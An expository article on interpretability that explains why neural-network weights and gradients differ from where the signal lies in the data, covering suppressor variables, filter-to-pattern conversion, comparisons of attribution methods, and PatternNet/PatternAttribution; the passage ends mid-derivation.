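# Signal and distractor in explanations of neural networks: why weights and gradients differ from what the data encode

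## Filters, patterns, signals and distractors

In research on explaining neural networks, the *signal* is the part of an input that carries the quantity a model predicts, and the *distractor* is the part that varies for unrelated reasons. A model that predicts well has to pick up the signal and cancel the distractor, and its weights reflect both tasks. The weights are therefore a poor guide to where the information is in the data, since a large weight may belong to a feature that only helps cancel the distractor. Statisticians working on psychological tests noticed such features around 1940. Brain-imaging researchers warned about this problem in interpreting weights in the early 2010s, and a group in Berlin and at Google then applied the warning to neural networks.

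### Models, gradients and attribution maps

A linear model takes a list of numbers, called features, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. With features x = (x₁, x₂, …) and weights w = (w₁, w₂, …), the output is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, usually plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights until the output is close to a target y, such as a diagnosis or a price, on a set of recorded examples. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron is a linear model with one extra step, which replaces negative sums with zero. Deep networks stack many layers of these neurons, and each layer takes the outputs of the layer below as its features.

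The gradient of a model contains one slope for each feature, which is how much the output changes per unit of change in that feature while the others stay fixed. In a linear model, each slope is the feature's weight, so the gradient is the weight vector. In a ReLU network, the gradient differs from input to input because different neurons are active. For any single input, though, the active neurons together compute a linear function, which is one reason results about linear models are relevant to deep networks.

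An attribution map gives each input feature a score meant to express how much that feature matters to the output. For images, people usually display the scores as a heat map over the pixels. Gradient saliency uses the gradient itself as the map. Guided BackProp computes the gradient in the same way, but also sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output value back layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs according to what each contributed. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output on each, and fits a small linear model whose weights serve as the scores. SHAP approximates Shapley values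 from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature joins a set of others, taken over all the orders in which features could join.

### A model with two features

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, use a toy example small enough to check by hand. Each data point has two features and is the sum of two components:

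x = y(1, 0) + e(1, 1)

Here y is the target, a number between −1 and 1, and e is a random number unrelated to y. The first feature is therefore y + e, while the second is e alone. A linear model with weights w = (1, −1) subtracts the second feature from the first and recovers y exactly. Three data points show how this works:

| Point | y | e | First feature | Second feature | Output of w = (1, −1) |
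|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Points A and B have the same second feature but opposite targets, while A and C have the same target but very different second features. Someone who saw only the second feature could only guess at y. The first feature alone is also unreliable, since it is higher at B than at C although y is lower at B. The subtraction gives the correct target at all three points, and it requires a weight on the second feature exactly as large as the weight on the first.

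Two conditions fix these weights: w·(1, 0) = 1, so that y comes through at its proper size, and w·(1, 1) = 0, so that e drops out. The weights change with the direction of the distractor, even though the second feature carries no information about y in any of these cases. If the distractor runs along (1, 2), the weights are (1, −½). If it runs along (2, 1), they are (1, −2), and the useless feature has twice the weight of the useful one in magnitude. A distractor along (1, −1) gives (1, 1), which reverses the sign of the second weight. Only a distractor along (0, 1), which leaves the first feature clean, gives the weights (1, 0) that a naive reader would expect.

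Changes to the signal have much less effect on the direction of the weights. If the distractor is again (1, 1) and the signal vector is lengthened from (1, 0) to (2, 0), the weights shrink to (½, −½) but keep their direction. With two features, even rotating the signal vector doesn't change the line along which w lies, because only one line is perpendicular to the distractor. For a signal along (1, ½), the weights are (2, −2), so the second feature has a negative weight even though it now rises with y. With more features and few distractors, the signal regains some influence, so Kindermans and colleagues conclude that, in general, distractors *largely* determine the direction of the weights.

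We therefore can't determine the signal's direction from the weights alone. If w = (1, −1), the signal might run along (1, 0), but (0, −1) and (3, 2) also satisfy the first condition, and we need the data to distinguish between them.

All of this depends on the disturbance affecting several features together. If each feature instead receives independent noise of equal strength, no choice of weights can subtract it, and only averaging over repeated measurements reduces it. The smallest weight vector that meets the first condition then points along the signal, so reading the weights does not mislead. Kindermans and colleagues note that shared disturbance and independent noise both shape the weights in practice. How badly weights mislead is therefore an empirical question that depends on how much shared disturbance the dataset contains.

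### The vocabulary

The weight vector w is the *filter*, which extracts y from the data. The *pattern* is the direction in which the input varies when y varies, here (1, 0). The signal is the pattern multiplied by y, which is y(1, 0), and the distractor is the rest of the input, e(1, 1). At point A, the input (2.5, 2) splits into a signal of (0.5, 0) and a distractor of (2, 2). The filter gives 0.5 when applied to the signal and zero when applied to the distractor.

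The same point shows how attribution maps can go wrong. Gradient saliency returns the filter, (1, −1). The basic form of LRP, on a linear model, multiplies each feature by its weight and returns (2.5, −2). These scores add up to the right output, but they consist mostly of the distractor's contribution, (2, −2), which cancels in the sum but remains in the map. Kindermans and colleagues regard the filter multiplied by the signal alone as the optimal attribution for a linear model. At point A this gives (0.5, 0), which assigns nothing to the second feature.

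A *suppressor variable* is a feature that has no statistical association with the target but still improves the prediction, because it helps to cancel a distractor in another feature. A suppressor, such as the second feature in the example, is a single feature, whereas a distractor is a component of the data that usually spreads over several features, as e(1, 1) does. The first feature contains as much of the distractor as the second but is not a suppressor, because it also contains y. A distractor can also occur without a suppressor. When the signal runs along (1, ½), both features carry information about y, and the weights are as confusing as before.

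In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that is associated with blood pressure but not with age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. To use invented figures, suppose a typical reading is 115 for a thirty-year-old and 135 for a seventy-year-old. A reading of 135 is then a warning sign in the younger patient but normal in the older one. An accurate model has to subtract the normal level for the patient's age, so it needs age as an input and puts weight on it. Age is the suppressor, and the age-related variation in the readings is the distractor.

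A doctor who saw age high on a list of important features might conclude that the disease is more common in older people, which is false in this case. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes the same mistake with sex instead of age. In its example, a disease marker has different normal levels in men and women, the model uses sex to correct for this, and a clinician mistakes sex for a risk factor. According to Haufe and colleagues, a model could correct for lighting and weather in photographs in the same way.

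Whether variation is a distractor depends on the question. If the task were to estimate a patient's age from a blood-pressure reading, the age-related variation would be the signal.

### From test scores to neural networks

The idea of a suppressor is much older than practical neural networks. Pandey and Elliott (2010), in *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research*, trace it to Mendershausen, who wrote of "clearing variates" in 1939, and to the psychologist Paul Horst, who in 1941 divided the inputs of a regression into prediction variables and suppression variables. The prediction variables correlated appreciably with the outcome. The suppression variables hardly correlated with the outcome but did correlate with the prediction variables, and Horst expected them to receive negative weights, as the second feature does in the example above.

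In 1974 Conger broadened the term "suppressor" to cover any variable whose inclusion raises the regression weight of another variable, whatever its own relation to the outcome. The second feature in the (1, ½) case would be a suppressor under this definition, though not under Horst's. Writers on machine-learning explanations, including Haufe and Wilming, have kept the narrower definition, in which a suppressor has no association with the target.

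Psychologists and social scientists mostly welcomed suppressors. Pandey and Elliott cite a 2003 study by Walker of administrators' salaries at private educational institutions, in which level of education had a correlation of only 0.014 with salary. Yet adding it to the regression raised the share of variance explained from 22% to 36%. Pandey and Elliott wanted researchers not to discard such variables just because they correlate weakly with the outcome. This is sound advice for prediction, but the weights can mislead anyone who reads them as showing which variables carry information about the outcome.

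Brain-imaging researchers trained linear classifiers on recordings of brain activity to distinguish two experimental conditions. They then plotted the weights over the head or brain and took large weights to mark the regions involved. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why this practice fails. Their simplest example uses the same arithmetic as the one above. One channel records the brain signal plus a heartbeat, another records only the heartbeat, and the best classifier subtracts the second from the first.

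In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the averages of two classes differ only on the first channel. That channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, while the second has a correlation of only 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92, with twice as much weight on the second channel as on the first. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut, and who removes the wrong tissue and leaves in place the tissue that should have been removed.

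Haufe and colleagues base their diagnosis on a distinction between two kinds of model. A *backward model* predicts the target from the data, as a classifier does, and its parameters are filters. A *forward model* describes how the data arise from the target, and its parameters are patterns. Only the patterns show which channels contain the signal. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to locate a brain function, but hardly at all to someone building a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient, where the whole aim is accurate extraction and a filter is the right tool. Building on work by Parra and others from 2005 onward, Haufe and colleagues also gave a formula that uses the data's covariances to turn any linear filter into its pattern.

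Several features of this field made the problem likely to become pressing there. In electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, the tissues of the head conduct and blur the electrical activity, so every electrode picks up a mixture of many brain processes along with artefacts such as the heartbeat. Channels therefore normally share disturbances, and this is the condition under which filters and patterns differ. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, likewise attribute the difficulty of reading such maps to high correlations between predictors, low signal-to-noise ratios and the large number of dimensions. The field also relied heavily on linear models, which often decoded about as accurately as more complicated ones. Researchers thus had many weight vectors to plot, and each weight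 belonged to a sensor or brain location they wanted to draw conclusions about.

Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) extended these ideas to neural networks in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks*. One of them, Sven Dähne, had also worked on the 2013 brain-imaging paper. They noted that methods for explaining networks relied mainly on gradients, although neuroimaging researchers considered gradients unsuitable for interpretation. They treated each neuron as a small linear decoder with its own signal and distractor, and worked out the implicit assumptions about the data behind each explanation method. Using the basic form of LRP amounts to assuming that the input contains no noise, while following the gradient amounts to assuming that the signal lies along the weights.

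In a small experiment, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 neurons on images of handwritten digits, with increasing amounts of random noise in the pixels, and compared the heat maps by eye. The LRP maps were crisp on clean images and deteriorated as the noise grew. Maps from a new rule, which estimated each neuron's pattern from data, deteriorated much less and concentrated on the centre of the image, where the digits differ from one another. This was a weak test of the theory because pixel noise is unstructured, and no filter can subtract unstructured noise. They themselves asked for benchmark tasks in which the relevant component is known.

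Based on this observation, the 2017 paper that contains the two-feature example argues that a method for explaining neural networks should at least give the right answer for linear models, because they are the simplest neural networks. If the right answer is the signal, Guided BackProp and LRP fail on that example. The paper introduced two methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, that learn the patterns from data and give the right answer.

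Kindermans and colleagues classed gradient saliency as a description of the *function*, meaning the operations a model uses to extract y, and for that purpose (1, −1) is the correct answer. They objected to presenting the filter as a picture of what the model had detected.

A failure on two features does not settle what happens in a network with millions of weights. Kindermans and colleagues offered measurements on a large image classifier, and an argument they called intuitive, to connect the two. The argument is that successive layers make a network's output insensitive to more and more irrelevant changes in the input, and cancelling a distractor is one way to do this. If deep networks work this way, their neurons should have filters that differ from their patterns, as the two-feature model does.

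## What can be proved about linear models

One extra regression converts a linear model's filter to a pattern. Training regresses the target on the data, and the conversion then regresses each feature on the model's output. The slopes are the entries of the pattern. Algebra is enough to show when this conversion removes a suppressor, when it fails to, and what other explanation methods produce for the same model.

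### From filter to pattern

Suppose a linear model computes one or more outputs s = Wᵀx from the data x. Each column of W is a filter, and every feature has an average of zero. In their 2013 brain-imaging paper, Haufe and colleagues look for the forward model that goes with it:

x = As + ε

Each column of A is a pattern, and ε is the part of the data that the outputs don't explain. This equation alone doesn't determine A, because any choice of A satisfies it with some ε. Haufe and colleagues therefore require ε to be uncorrelated with s. Any part of ε that correlated with an output would belong in the pattern.

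Taking the covariance of both sides with s makes ε drop out and leaves Cov(x, s) = A Cov(s). Since s is Wᵀx, the left-hand side equals Cov(x)W. We can then multiply by the inverse of Cov(s), which exists as long as no output is a combination of the others:

A = Cov(x) W Cov(s)⁻¹

Exactly one A meets the condition. It is also the A that brings As closest to the data in the least-squares sense, which is how Parra and others reached the same formula in 2005. With a single output, the formula becomes

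a = Cov(x, output) / Var(output)

and each entry is the slope of an ordinary regression line for one feature against the output. In the earlier example, with a signal along (1, 0) and a distractor along (1, 1), the output of the filter (1, −1) is y. The first feature, y + e, rises by one unit per unit of y, and the second, e, does not covary with y at all. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), as it should be.

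A pattern entry describes how much a feature typically moves with the output while the other features vary as they usually do in the data, whereas a weight describes their relationship with the other features held fixed. The formula for the pattern therefore needs the data's covariances, except when the model has as many independent outputs as features, in which case A is the inverse of Wᵀ. With fewer outputs, the pseudo-inverse, the standard substitute for an inverse, does not work. For the filter (1, −1), it gives (½, −½), which is the same filter at half the length.

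### What least squares guarantees

When a linear model minimises squared error, its errors are uncorrelated with every feature. Otherwise a small change to one of the weights would reduce the squared error. So each feature has the same covariance with the model's output as with the target. A suppressor has no covariance with the target, so its entry in the pattern is zero.

The same holds for linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier whose weights are Cov(x)⁻¹ times the difference between the two class averages. Multiplying the weights by Cov(x) cancels the inverse and leaves the difference in averages, which is zero for a suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives this as a case where the conversion removes suppressors completely, if the classifier has no regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

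Haufe and colleagues conclude from this result that, for these models, a researcher could find everything in the pattern by computing the covariance of each feature with the target, one at a time, without training a model. Combining the features improves the prediction but adds nothing to the pattern. The conversion is more useful when there is no recorded target, as when an algorithm separates a brain recording into unknown sources, or when the model is not a plain least-squares fit. In the second case, though, the guarantee about suppressors no longer holds exactly.

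### When filter and pattern coincide

With one output, the pattern is proportional to Cov(x)w, so filter and pattern have the same direction whenever multiplying by the covariance matrix doesn't rotate w. This is true of any filter if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. If the features are uncorrelated but have unequal variances, the entries of the filter and pattern still have the same signs and zeros, but not the same relative sizes.

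The directions also agree when every distractor is orthogonal to the signal, even if the distractors are strong, because a filter that points along the signal already cancels them.

Isotropic noise, meaning independent noise of equal strength in every feature, does not rotate the filter away from the signal either. It adds the same variance to the output of a filter of a given length whichever way the filter points, so turning away from the signal would lose signal without reducing the noise. It does shorten the best filter, which Kindermans and colleagues note is the same effect as penalising large weights. For example, if the signal runs along (1, 0), and y and the noise in each feature all have variance 1, the least-squares filter is (½, 0).

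When a distractor and independent noise occur together, the filter only partly cancels the distractor. Suppose we add independent noise of variance σ² to both features of the earlier example, where the distractor runs along (1, 1), and let e have variance 1. The best ratio of the second weight to the first is then −1/(1 + σ²). This ratio is −1 without noise, −½ when the noise is as strong as the distractor, and approaches zero as σ² grows.

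### A noisy problem with a known answer

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, set up a small classification problem in which they could work out the output of many explanation methods by hand. The class z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the features are

x₁ = z + η₁ and x₂ = η₂

The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are Gaussian, with variances s₁² and s₂² and correlation c. The second feature carries no information about the class, but when c is not zero it helps to predict the noise in the first. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the target, so any score for x₂ other than zero is a false-positive attribution. (Whether suppressors ought to count as important is a separate dispute.)

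The best possible classifier is linear. Scaled to length 1, its weights are w₁ = α and w₂ = −αcs₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + c²s₁²/s₂²). With c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71, so the suppressor has a slightly larger weight in absolute value than the only informative feature. A classifier that uses x₁ alone is right about 87% of the time, and adding the suppressor raises this to about 97%.

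Other settings make the imbalance worse. With c = −0.8, s₁² = 1 and s₂² = 0.15, the suppressor has more than twice the weight of the informative feature. Wilming and colleagues point out that keeping only the top-ranked features would therefore not solve the problem.

The pattern entry for x₂ is zero at every setting. For x₁, Wilming and colleagues report αs₁²(1 − c²), which is about 0.20 here. They use the covariance within each class, which leaves out the variation between classes. With the total covariance, which the Haufe formula uses, the entry is about 0.91, and dividing by the variance of the output gives 1.42. The choice of covariance affects only the entry for x₁, because x₂ has the same average in both classes.

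Whitening the data before training, so that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, makes filters and patterns agree, but the weights can still mislead about the original features. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, applied five whitening transformations to this two-feature problem, and four of them left a non-zero weight on the second feature. With the numbers above, the standard version gives weights of about 0.82 and −0.32. The filter and pattern now coincide, as the theory predicts. The weights correctly describe the new features, since the new second feature is a mixture of the original two, −0.32x₁ + 1.64x₂, and is associated with the class.

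The transformation that did remove the suppressor replaces each feature with what remains after regressing it on the others. For x₁, this remainder is roughly x₁ − 1.01x₂, which is the best classifier up to scale, so the second feature adds nothing. Clark and colleagues note that the result does not carry over to data with more features.

### Which methods give credit to the suppressor

The table shows the result of applying each method to the best classifier, f = 0.70x₁ − 0.71x₂. Here b₁ and b₂ are the baseline values for Integrated Gradients, and h = x₁ − tanh(1.25x₁) is the expected noise in the first feature given its value.

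| Method | What it computes | Informative feature x₁ | Suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| LIME | Weights of a local linear copy | Proportional to 0.70 | Proportional to −0.71 |
| SHAP, marginal | Shapley value, with unknown features drawn independently | 0.70x₁ | −0.71x₂ |
| SHAP, conditional | Shapley value, with unknown features inferred from known ones | 0.70x₁ − 0.22h − 0.36x₂ | 0.22h − 0.36x₂ |
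| Integrated Gradients | Average gradient times distance from baseline | 0.70(x₁ − b₁) | −0.71(x₂ − b₂) |
| Partial dependence | Average output at a fixed value of one feature, the other drawn independently | 0.70x₁ | −0.71x₂ |
| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error after shuffling the feature | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Pixel flipping | Rise in squared error after removing the feature | 1.02 | 0.25 |
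| Counterfactual | Smallest change that reaches the decision boundary | −0.70f | 0.71f |
| Pattern | Slope of the feature on the output | 1.42 | 0 |
| FIRM | Spread of the expected output across values of one feature | Above 0 | 0 |
| M-plot | Expected output given one feature | 0.70x₁ − 0.45h | 0 |
| Shapley with R², full model | Share of variance explained, without retraining | 0.52 | 0 |

The entry for LIME relies on an earlier proof by Garreau and von Luxburg that LIME's weights are approximately proportional to the gradient when the model is linear and the sampling is Gaussian. For Integrated Gradients, Wilming and colleagues give an expression with squared feature values. The gradient of a linear model is constant, so the value should be the weight times the difference between the feature and its baseline. Their conclusion still holds because the suppressor gets a nonzero score whenever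 it differs from its baseline.

The counterfactual may be the easiest of these results to misread. For the input (1, 0), the nearest point on the decision boundary is about (0.51, 0.50), which means changing both features by about half a unit. A reader could well infer, wrongly, that the second feature is related to the class.

The pattern, FIRM and the M-plot give the suppressor x₂ a zero because they relate the output to one feature at a time. If we know only x₂, the expected output is zero for any value of x₂, because the expected noise in x₁ cancels the direct effect of x₂. Wilming and colleagues attribute the zeros to the use of the training data's statistics, including its correlations. This can't be the whole explanation, because conditional SHAP uses the same correlations and still gives the suppressor a score. Conditional SHAP averages the zero with a second term, the change in expected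 output when x₂ becomes known after x₁. In that case x₂ is informative, so half the effect ends up in its score. The score also depends on x₁, so it can differ from zero even when x₂ is at its average.

The suppressor's zero score for Shapley values with R² is less robust because it depends on an approximation. R² is the share of the target's variance that a model explains, and Wilming and colleagues get the zero by splitting the full model's R² into one term for each feature. Training a new model for each subset of features, as the method's inventors intended, gives the suppressor a non-zero score. With ordinary least squares, the first feature alone explains about 56% of the variance and the two features together explain about 78%. The Shapley value credits half of that gain to x₂, the suppressor. Martin and Haufe (2026) state in *cc-Shapley* that the zero holds only for this example and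 this approximation.

Martin and Haufe also show that more exact computation doesn't help. In their example, a doctor tests a patient for diabetes by measuring blood glucose after breakfast. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 per gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Without the noise, a reading of 129 could come from a healthy patient who ate 110 grams or from a diabetic patient who ate 10. For a given reading, a larger breakfast makes diabetes less likely because it accounts for more of the glucose. Exact Shapley values, computed from the true probabilities, therefore show carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes, and a reader could conclude that a big breakfast protects against it.

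Statisticians call this collider bias. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated, but both affect the reading, and they become associated once the reading is known. To correct for this, Martin and Haufe compute what would happen if someone set the other features to given values instead of observing them. Breakfast then gets a score of zero, but the method requires a causal diagram of the problem, which the data alone generally can't supply.

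### Why removal tests reward suppressors

Researchers often judge an attribution map with a faithfulness test, which removes the features the map ranks highest and measures how much the model's performance falls. Pixel flipping is the best-known version. Wilming and colleagues point out that such a test itself assigns importance to features, and they show that it assigns some to the suppressor.

In the two-feature problem, the squared error of the best classifier is about 0.23. Removing x₂ leaves f = 0.70x₁, and the error rises to about 0.48. The signal in the output is as strong as before, but nothing now cancels the noise in x₁. The rise of 0.25 equals the squared weight of the suppressor times its variance, 0.71² × 0.5.

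The same rule holds for every feature of every least-squares model. Removing feature j adds wⱼxⱼ to the model's error. Because the original error is uncorrelated with xⱼ, the mean squared error rises by exactly wⱼ²Var(xⱼ). Shuffling the feature instead doubles the rise, because the model loses the right values and also receives unrelated ones. Neither formula contains the feature's association with the target. Any suppressor with a non-zero weight therefore counts as important, and a map that leaves it out scores worse than one that includes it.

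With two features, removing x₁ always raises the error more than removing x₂ does, but this is no longer guaranteed when several features share the signal. Suppose ten electrodes each record a brain signal plus a heartbeat of equal variance, with a little independent noise, and an eleventh records only the heartbeat. A good model averages the ten and subtracts the eleventh, so the weights are roughly 0.1 for each of the ten and −1 for the eleventh. Removing one of the ten raises the error by about 0.02 times the variance of the signal. Removing the heartbeat electrode raises it by about the full variance, which is fifty times as much.

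The test correctly shows that the model would perform much worse without the heartbeat electrode, but a high score on the test is not evidence that a map shows where the signal is.

### When the cancelling is incomplete

The pattern formula describes the model's actual output, so if that output still contains some of the distractor, features that carry only the distractor can have nonzero entries in the pattern. In the earlier noise-free example, with y and e both of variance 1, replacing the ideal filter (1, −1) with (1, −0.5) gives the output y + 0.5e, which has variance 1.25. Its covariance is 1.5 with the first feature and 0.5 with the second, so the pattern is (1.2, 0.4). The suppressor's entry is now one third as large as the informative feature's.

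Ordinary training methods can produce such a filter. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on squared weights, gives (0.4, −0.2) on these data when the penalty equals the variance of y. This filter has the same direction, so its pattern has the same 3-to-1 ratio. As the penalty grows, the filter turns towards (1, 0) and the pattern approaches (1, 0.5). In that limit the model ignores the second feature, but the pattern still gives it half the score of the first, because the output contains the whole distractor, which covaries with the second feature. The filter would then be a better guide than the pattern to where the signal is.

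A leftover distractor does not always cause this trouble. If we add independent noise of variance 1 to both features, the least-squares filter also points along (1, −0.5). Its output again contains half the distractor, but also some of the second feature's own noise, with a negative sign. The covariances of these two leftovers with the second feature cancel, so that feature's pattern entry is zero. The trouble depends on whether the model's error is correlated with the suppressor. Least squares ensures that they are uncorrelated on the training data, but penalties, other loss functions and unfinished training may not.

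Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated 64-channel data made up of 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% other noise. They created 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each and trained three versions of a logistic classifier, one without a penalty and two with penalties tuned by cross-validation. The filters correlated with the true signal pattern at only 0.44 to 0.76, and all of them placed large weights on a corner of the grid that contained no signal. The converted patterns correlated with it at 0.96 to 0.99, including those from the penalised classifiers, so the leak can be small with plenty of data and a well-chosen penalty. Haufe and colleagues still advise checking how accurately a model predicts before interpreting its pattern.

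Penalties that favour sparse filters, with most weights at zero, do not solve the problem. A sparse filter may still need a nonzero weight on the suppressor, and the signal it extracts may be spread over many channels.

*Correlation Constraints for Regression Models* (Treder, Shock and colleagues, 2021), a study of predicting age from brain scans, lists structure coefficients as another alternative to weights. They are closely related to the pattern, but use the correlation between each feature and the output instead of the covariance. They do not depend on the units of measurement, and they are zero for a suppressor whenever the pattern is. But a strong distractor lowers an informative channel's correlation with the signal, even when the channel contains as much signal as its neighbours. Haufe and colleagues saw this in the simulation when they related each channel directly to the class.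 The map of correlations matched the true pattern at 0.87, while the map of covariances did about as well as the converted patterns. Haufe and colleagues still see a use for correlations when a large artefact happens to be weakly correlated with the target, since the artefact would dominate a map of covariances.

### What a pattern cannot separate or detect

Even an exact pattern shows only association. If two brain processes tend to occur together, the pattern for one will also highlight channels that record the other, and Haufe and colleagues note that no analysis of the data can distinguish a natural link from one created by the experimental design. Real suppressors are also unlikely to be perfectly unrelated to the target. If x₂ contained a small share of the signal, its pattern entry would be small but not zero, and Wilming and colleagues concede that the correct importance of such a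 feature is unclear.

A more basic limit is that these measures miss information that exists only in combinations of features. Suppose two independent features are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the target is their product. This is the XOR problem, where the target depends on whether the features agree. The two features together determine the target, but neither alone helps predict it. The output of a network that solved the problem perfectly would have zero covariance with each feature, so the pattern would be (0, 0). The M-plot and FIRM would also show no effect for either feature, and neither feature would meet the criterion of statistical association with the target.

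Martin and Haufe use a product of two binary features to argue that one-at-a-time measures are not enough. They code the features as 0 and 1, but each feature then covaries with the product, so the argument needs features coded as −1 and 1, which make the product a form of XOR. With that coding, the argument applies to every method in the table that gives the suppressor a zero by relating the output to one feature at a time. The suppressor x₂ gets a zero because it is unrelated to the output on its own, and each XOR feature would get a zero for the same reason, even though the two together determine the output.

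## How PatternNet and PatternAttribution learn the signal

PatternNet and PatternAttribution extend the filter-to-pattern conversion to every neuron in a trained network. Hidden neurons have no recorded target, so Kindermans and colleagues use each neuron's own output instead. The signal is then the part of the neuron's input that carries that output. PatternNet passes the estimated signals back through the layers to produce an estimated image of what the network detected. PatternAttribution passes back how much each part of the signal contributes to the output and produces a heat map.

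### One equation, many unknowns

Take a neuron with filter w that computes y = w·x, followed by a ReLU. We can leave out the constant that neurons usually add, because it doesn't vary with the output. The input splits into a signal and a distractor, x = s + d, with

w·s = y and w·d = 0

The second condition follows from the first, since w·x = y. This leaves one equation, with one unknown for each of the neuron's inputs. For any direction u where w·u is not zero, the vector s = uy/(w·u) solves the equation.

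At point A of the earlier example, the signal could be (0.5, 0), (0, −0.5) or the whole input, (2.5, 2), because the filter (1, −1) gives 0.5 for all three. The choice is far wider in VGG-16, the image classifier in Kindermans and colleagues' main experiments, where a single neuron can have more than 25,000 inputs.

Any explanation that refers to the signal therefore needs a *signal estimator*, a rule S that takes the neuron's input x and returns an estimate S(x) of the signal in it.

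### A score for signal estimators

To compare estimators, Kindermans and colleagues ask whether the residual, x − S(x), still contains information about the output. If the estimator has captured the whole signal, the residual is pure distractor and should be useless for predicting y. Their quality measure is

ρ(S) = 1 − max over v of corr(w·x, v·(x − S(x)))

Here v is any set of weights applied to the residual, and ordinary regression of y on the residual finds the best v. ρ is 0 if some v recovers y exactly, and 1 if no v gives any correlation with y.

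A high score is necessary for a good estimator but doesn't guarantee one. An estimator that returns the whole input scores high because it leaves an empty residual, which can't predict anything, even though its estimate includes all of the distractor. The measure detects signal left in the residual, but not distractor included in the estimate.

The score also depends on how strong the distractor is. Suppose that y and e in the two-feature example both have variance 1, and that an estimator wrongly places the signal along the weights. Its estimate is (y/2, −y/2), which leaves y/2 + e in both features. This residual's correlation with y is 0.45, so ρ is 0.55. If the standard deviation of e were ten times larger, the estimate would be just as wrong, but ρ would rise to 0.95 because the larger distractor would lower the residual's correlation with y.

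### The estimators behind older methods

Kindermans and colleagues express the implicit assumptions of older methods as signal estimators. The basic form of LRP, the z-rule, corresponds to the identity estimator, S_x(x) = x, which treats the whole input as signal.

In 2016, Kindermans and colleagues proved that in networks with only ReLUs and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values), the z-rule gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input. At the top layer, the rule multiplies the neuron's output by wⱼxⱼ and divides by the sum of all such terms. That sum equals the output, so the two cancel and leave wⱼxⱼ, which is the gradient times the input. The same cancellation happens at each lower layer. Kindermans and colleagues thought the rule was safer in higher layers because earlier work had found less noise there.

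Another common choice is the filter-based estimator, which assumes that the signal lies along the weights:

S_w(x) = wy/(w·w)

Dividing by w·w scales the estimate so that applying the filter to it returns y. Kindermans and colleagues attribute this assumption to Guided BackProp and to DeConvNet, an older method that also sets negative values to zero in the backward pass but ignores which neurons were active in the forward pass. The two-feature example violates this assumption.

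### Learning the pattern of a linear neuron

Instead of assuming a direction for the signal, Kindermans and colleagues derive it from the quality measure. A score of 1 requires the residual to have zero covariance with y. Since the residual is x − S(x), this means

Cov(S(x), y) = Cov(x, y)

Many estimators satisfy this equation, including S_x. Kindermans and colleagues therefore add the assumption that the signal of a linear neuron is a fixed direction multiplied by the output, S_a(x) = ay. The left-hand side then becomes a Var(y), which gives

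a = Cov(x, y)/Var(y)

This is the pattern formula that Haufe and colleagues derived for brain imaging. It also makes w·a equal to 1, because the covariance of w·x with y is the variance of y. The estimated signal is therefore always scaled so that applying w to it gives y.

We turn an estimated signal into an attribution by multiplying it by the weights, feature by feature. The table shows the results of the three estimators on the two-feature example, where y and e both have variance 1.

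| Estimator | Estimated signal | Attribution | Attribution at point A | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_x, whole input | (y + e, e) | (y + e, −e) | (2.5, −2) | 1, trivially |
| S_w, along the weights | (y/2, −y/2) | (y/2, y/2) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.55 |
| S_a, learned pattern | (y, 0) | (y, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1 |

All three attributions add up to y, so the total doesn't show which one is right. S_x includes the distractor in the scores of both features. S_w removes the distractor but gives half the credit to the second feature, which contains only the distractor. Only S_a gives all the credit to the first feature.

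### Why a ReLU neuron needs two patterns

Because of its ReLU, a neuron only has to cancel distractors for inputs that make y positive. Its inputs may vary with y in a completely different way when y is negative, and a single regression over all the data would mix the two cases.

For example, suppose a neuron compares the brightness of two patches of an image, both measured relative to their averages, and e is a change in lighting that affects both. The filter is again (1, −1). When y is positive, the left patch is brighter by y, so the input is (y + e, e). When y is negative, the right patch is brighter by |y|, so the input is (e, |y| + e). If positive and negative values of y are equally common and equally spread out, the linear pattern is (½, −½). This pattern points in the same direction as the filter and attributes half of y to the right patch even when only the left patch has changed.

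The quality measure doesn't detect this mistake because the residual contains |y|/2 in both features, and this term is uncorrelated with y over the whole dataset, although it rises with y among the active inputs. S_a scores 1 by construction on the data used to fit it and can score lower only on new data.

Kindermans and colleagues therefore introduced a two-component estimator, S_a+−, which uses a pattern a₊ when y is positive and a pattern a₋ otherwise. To derive the patterns, they split the covariance of input and output into two parts:

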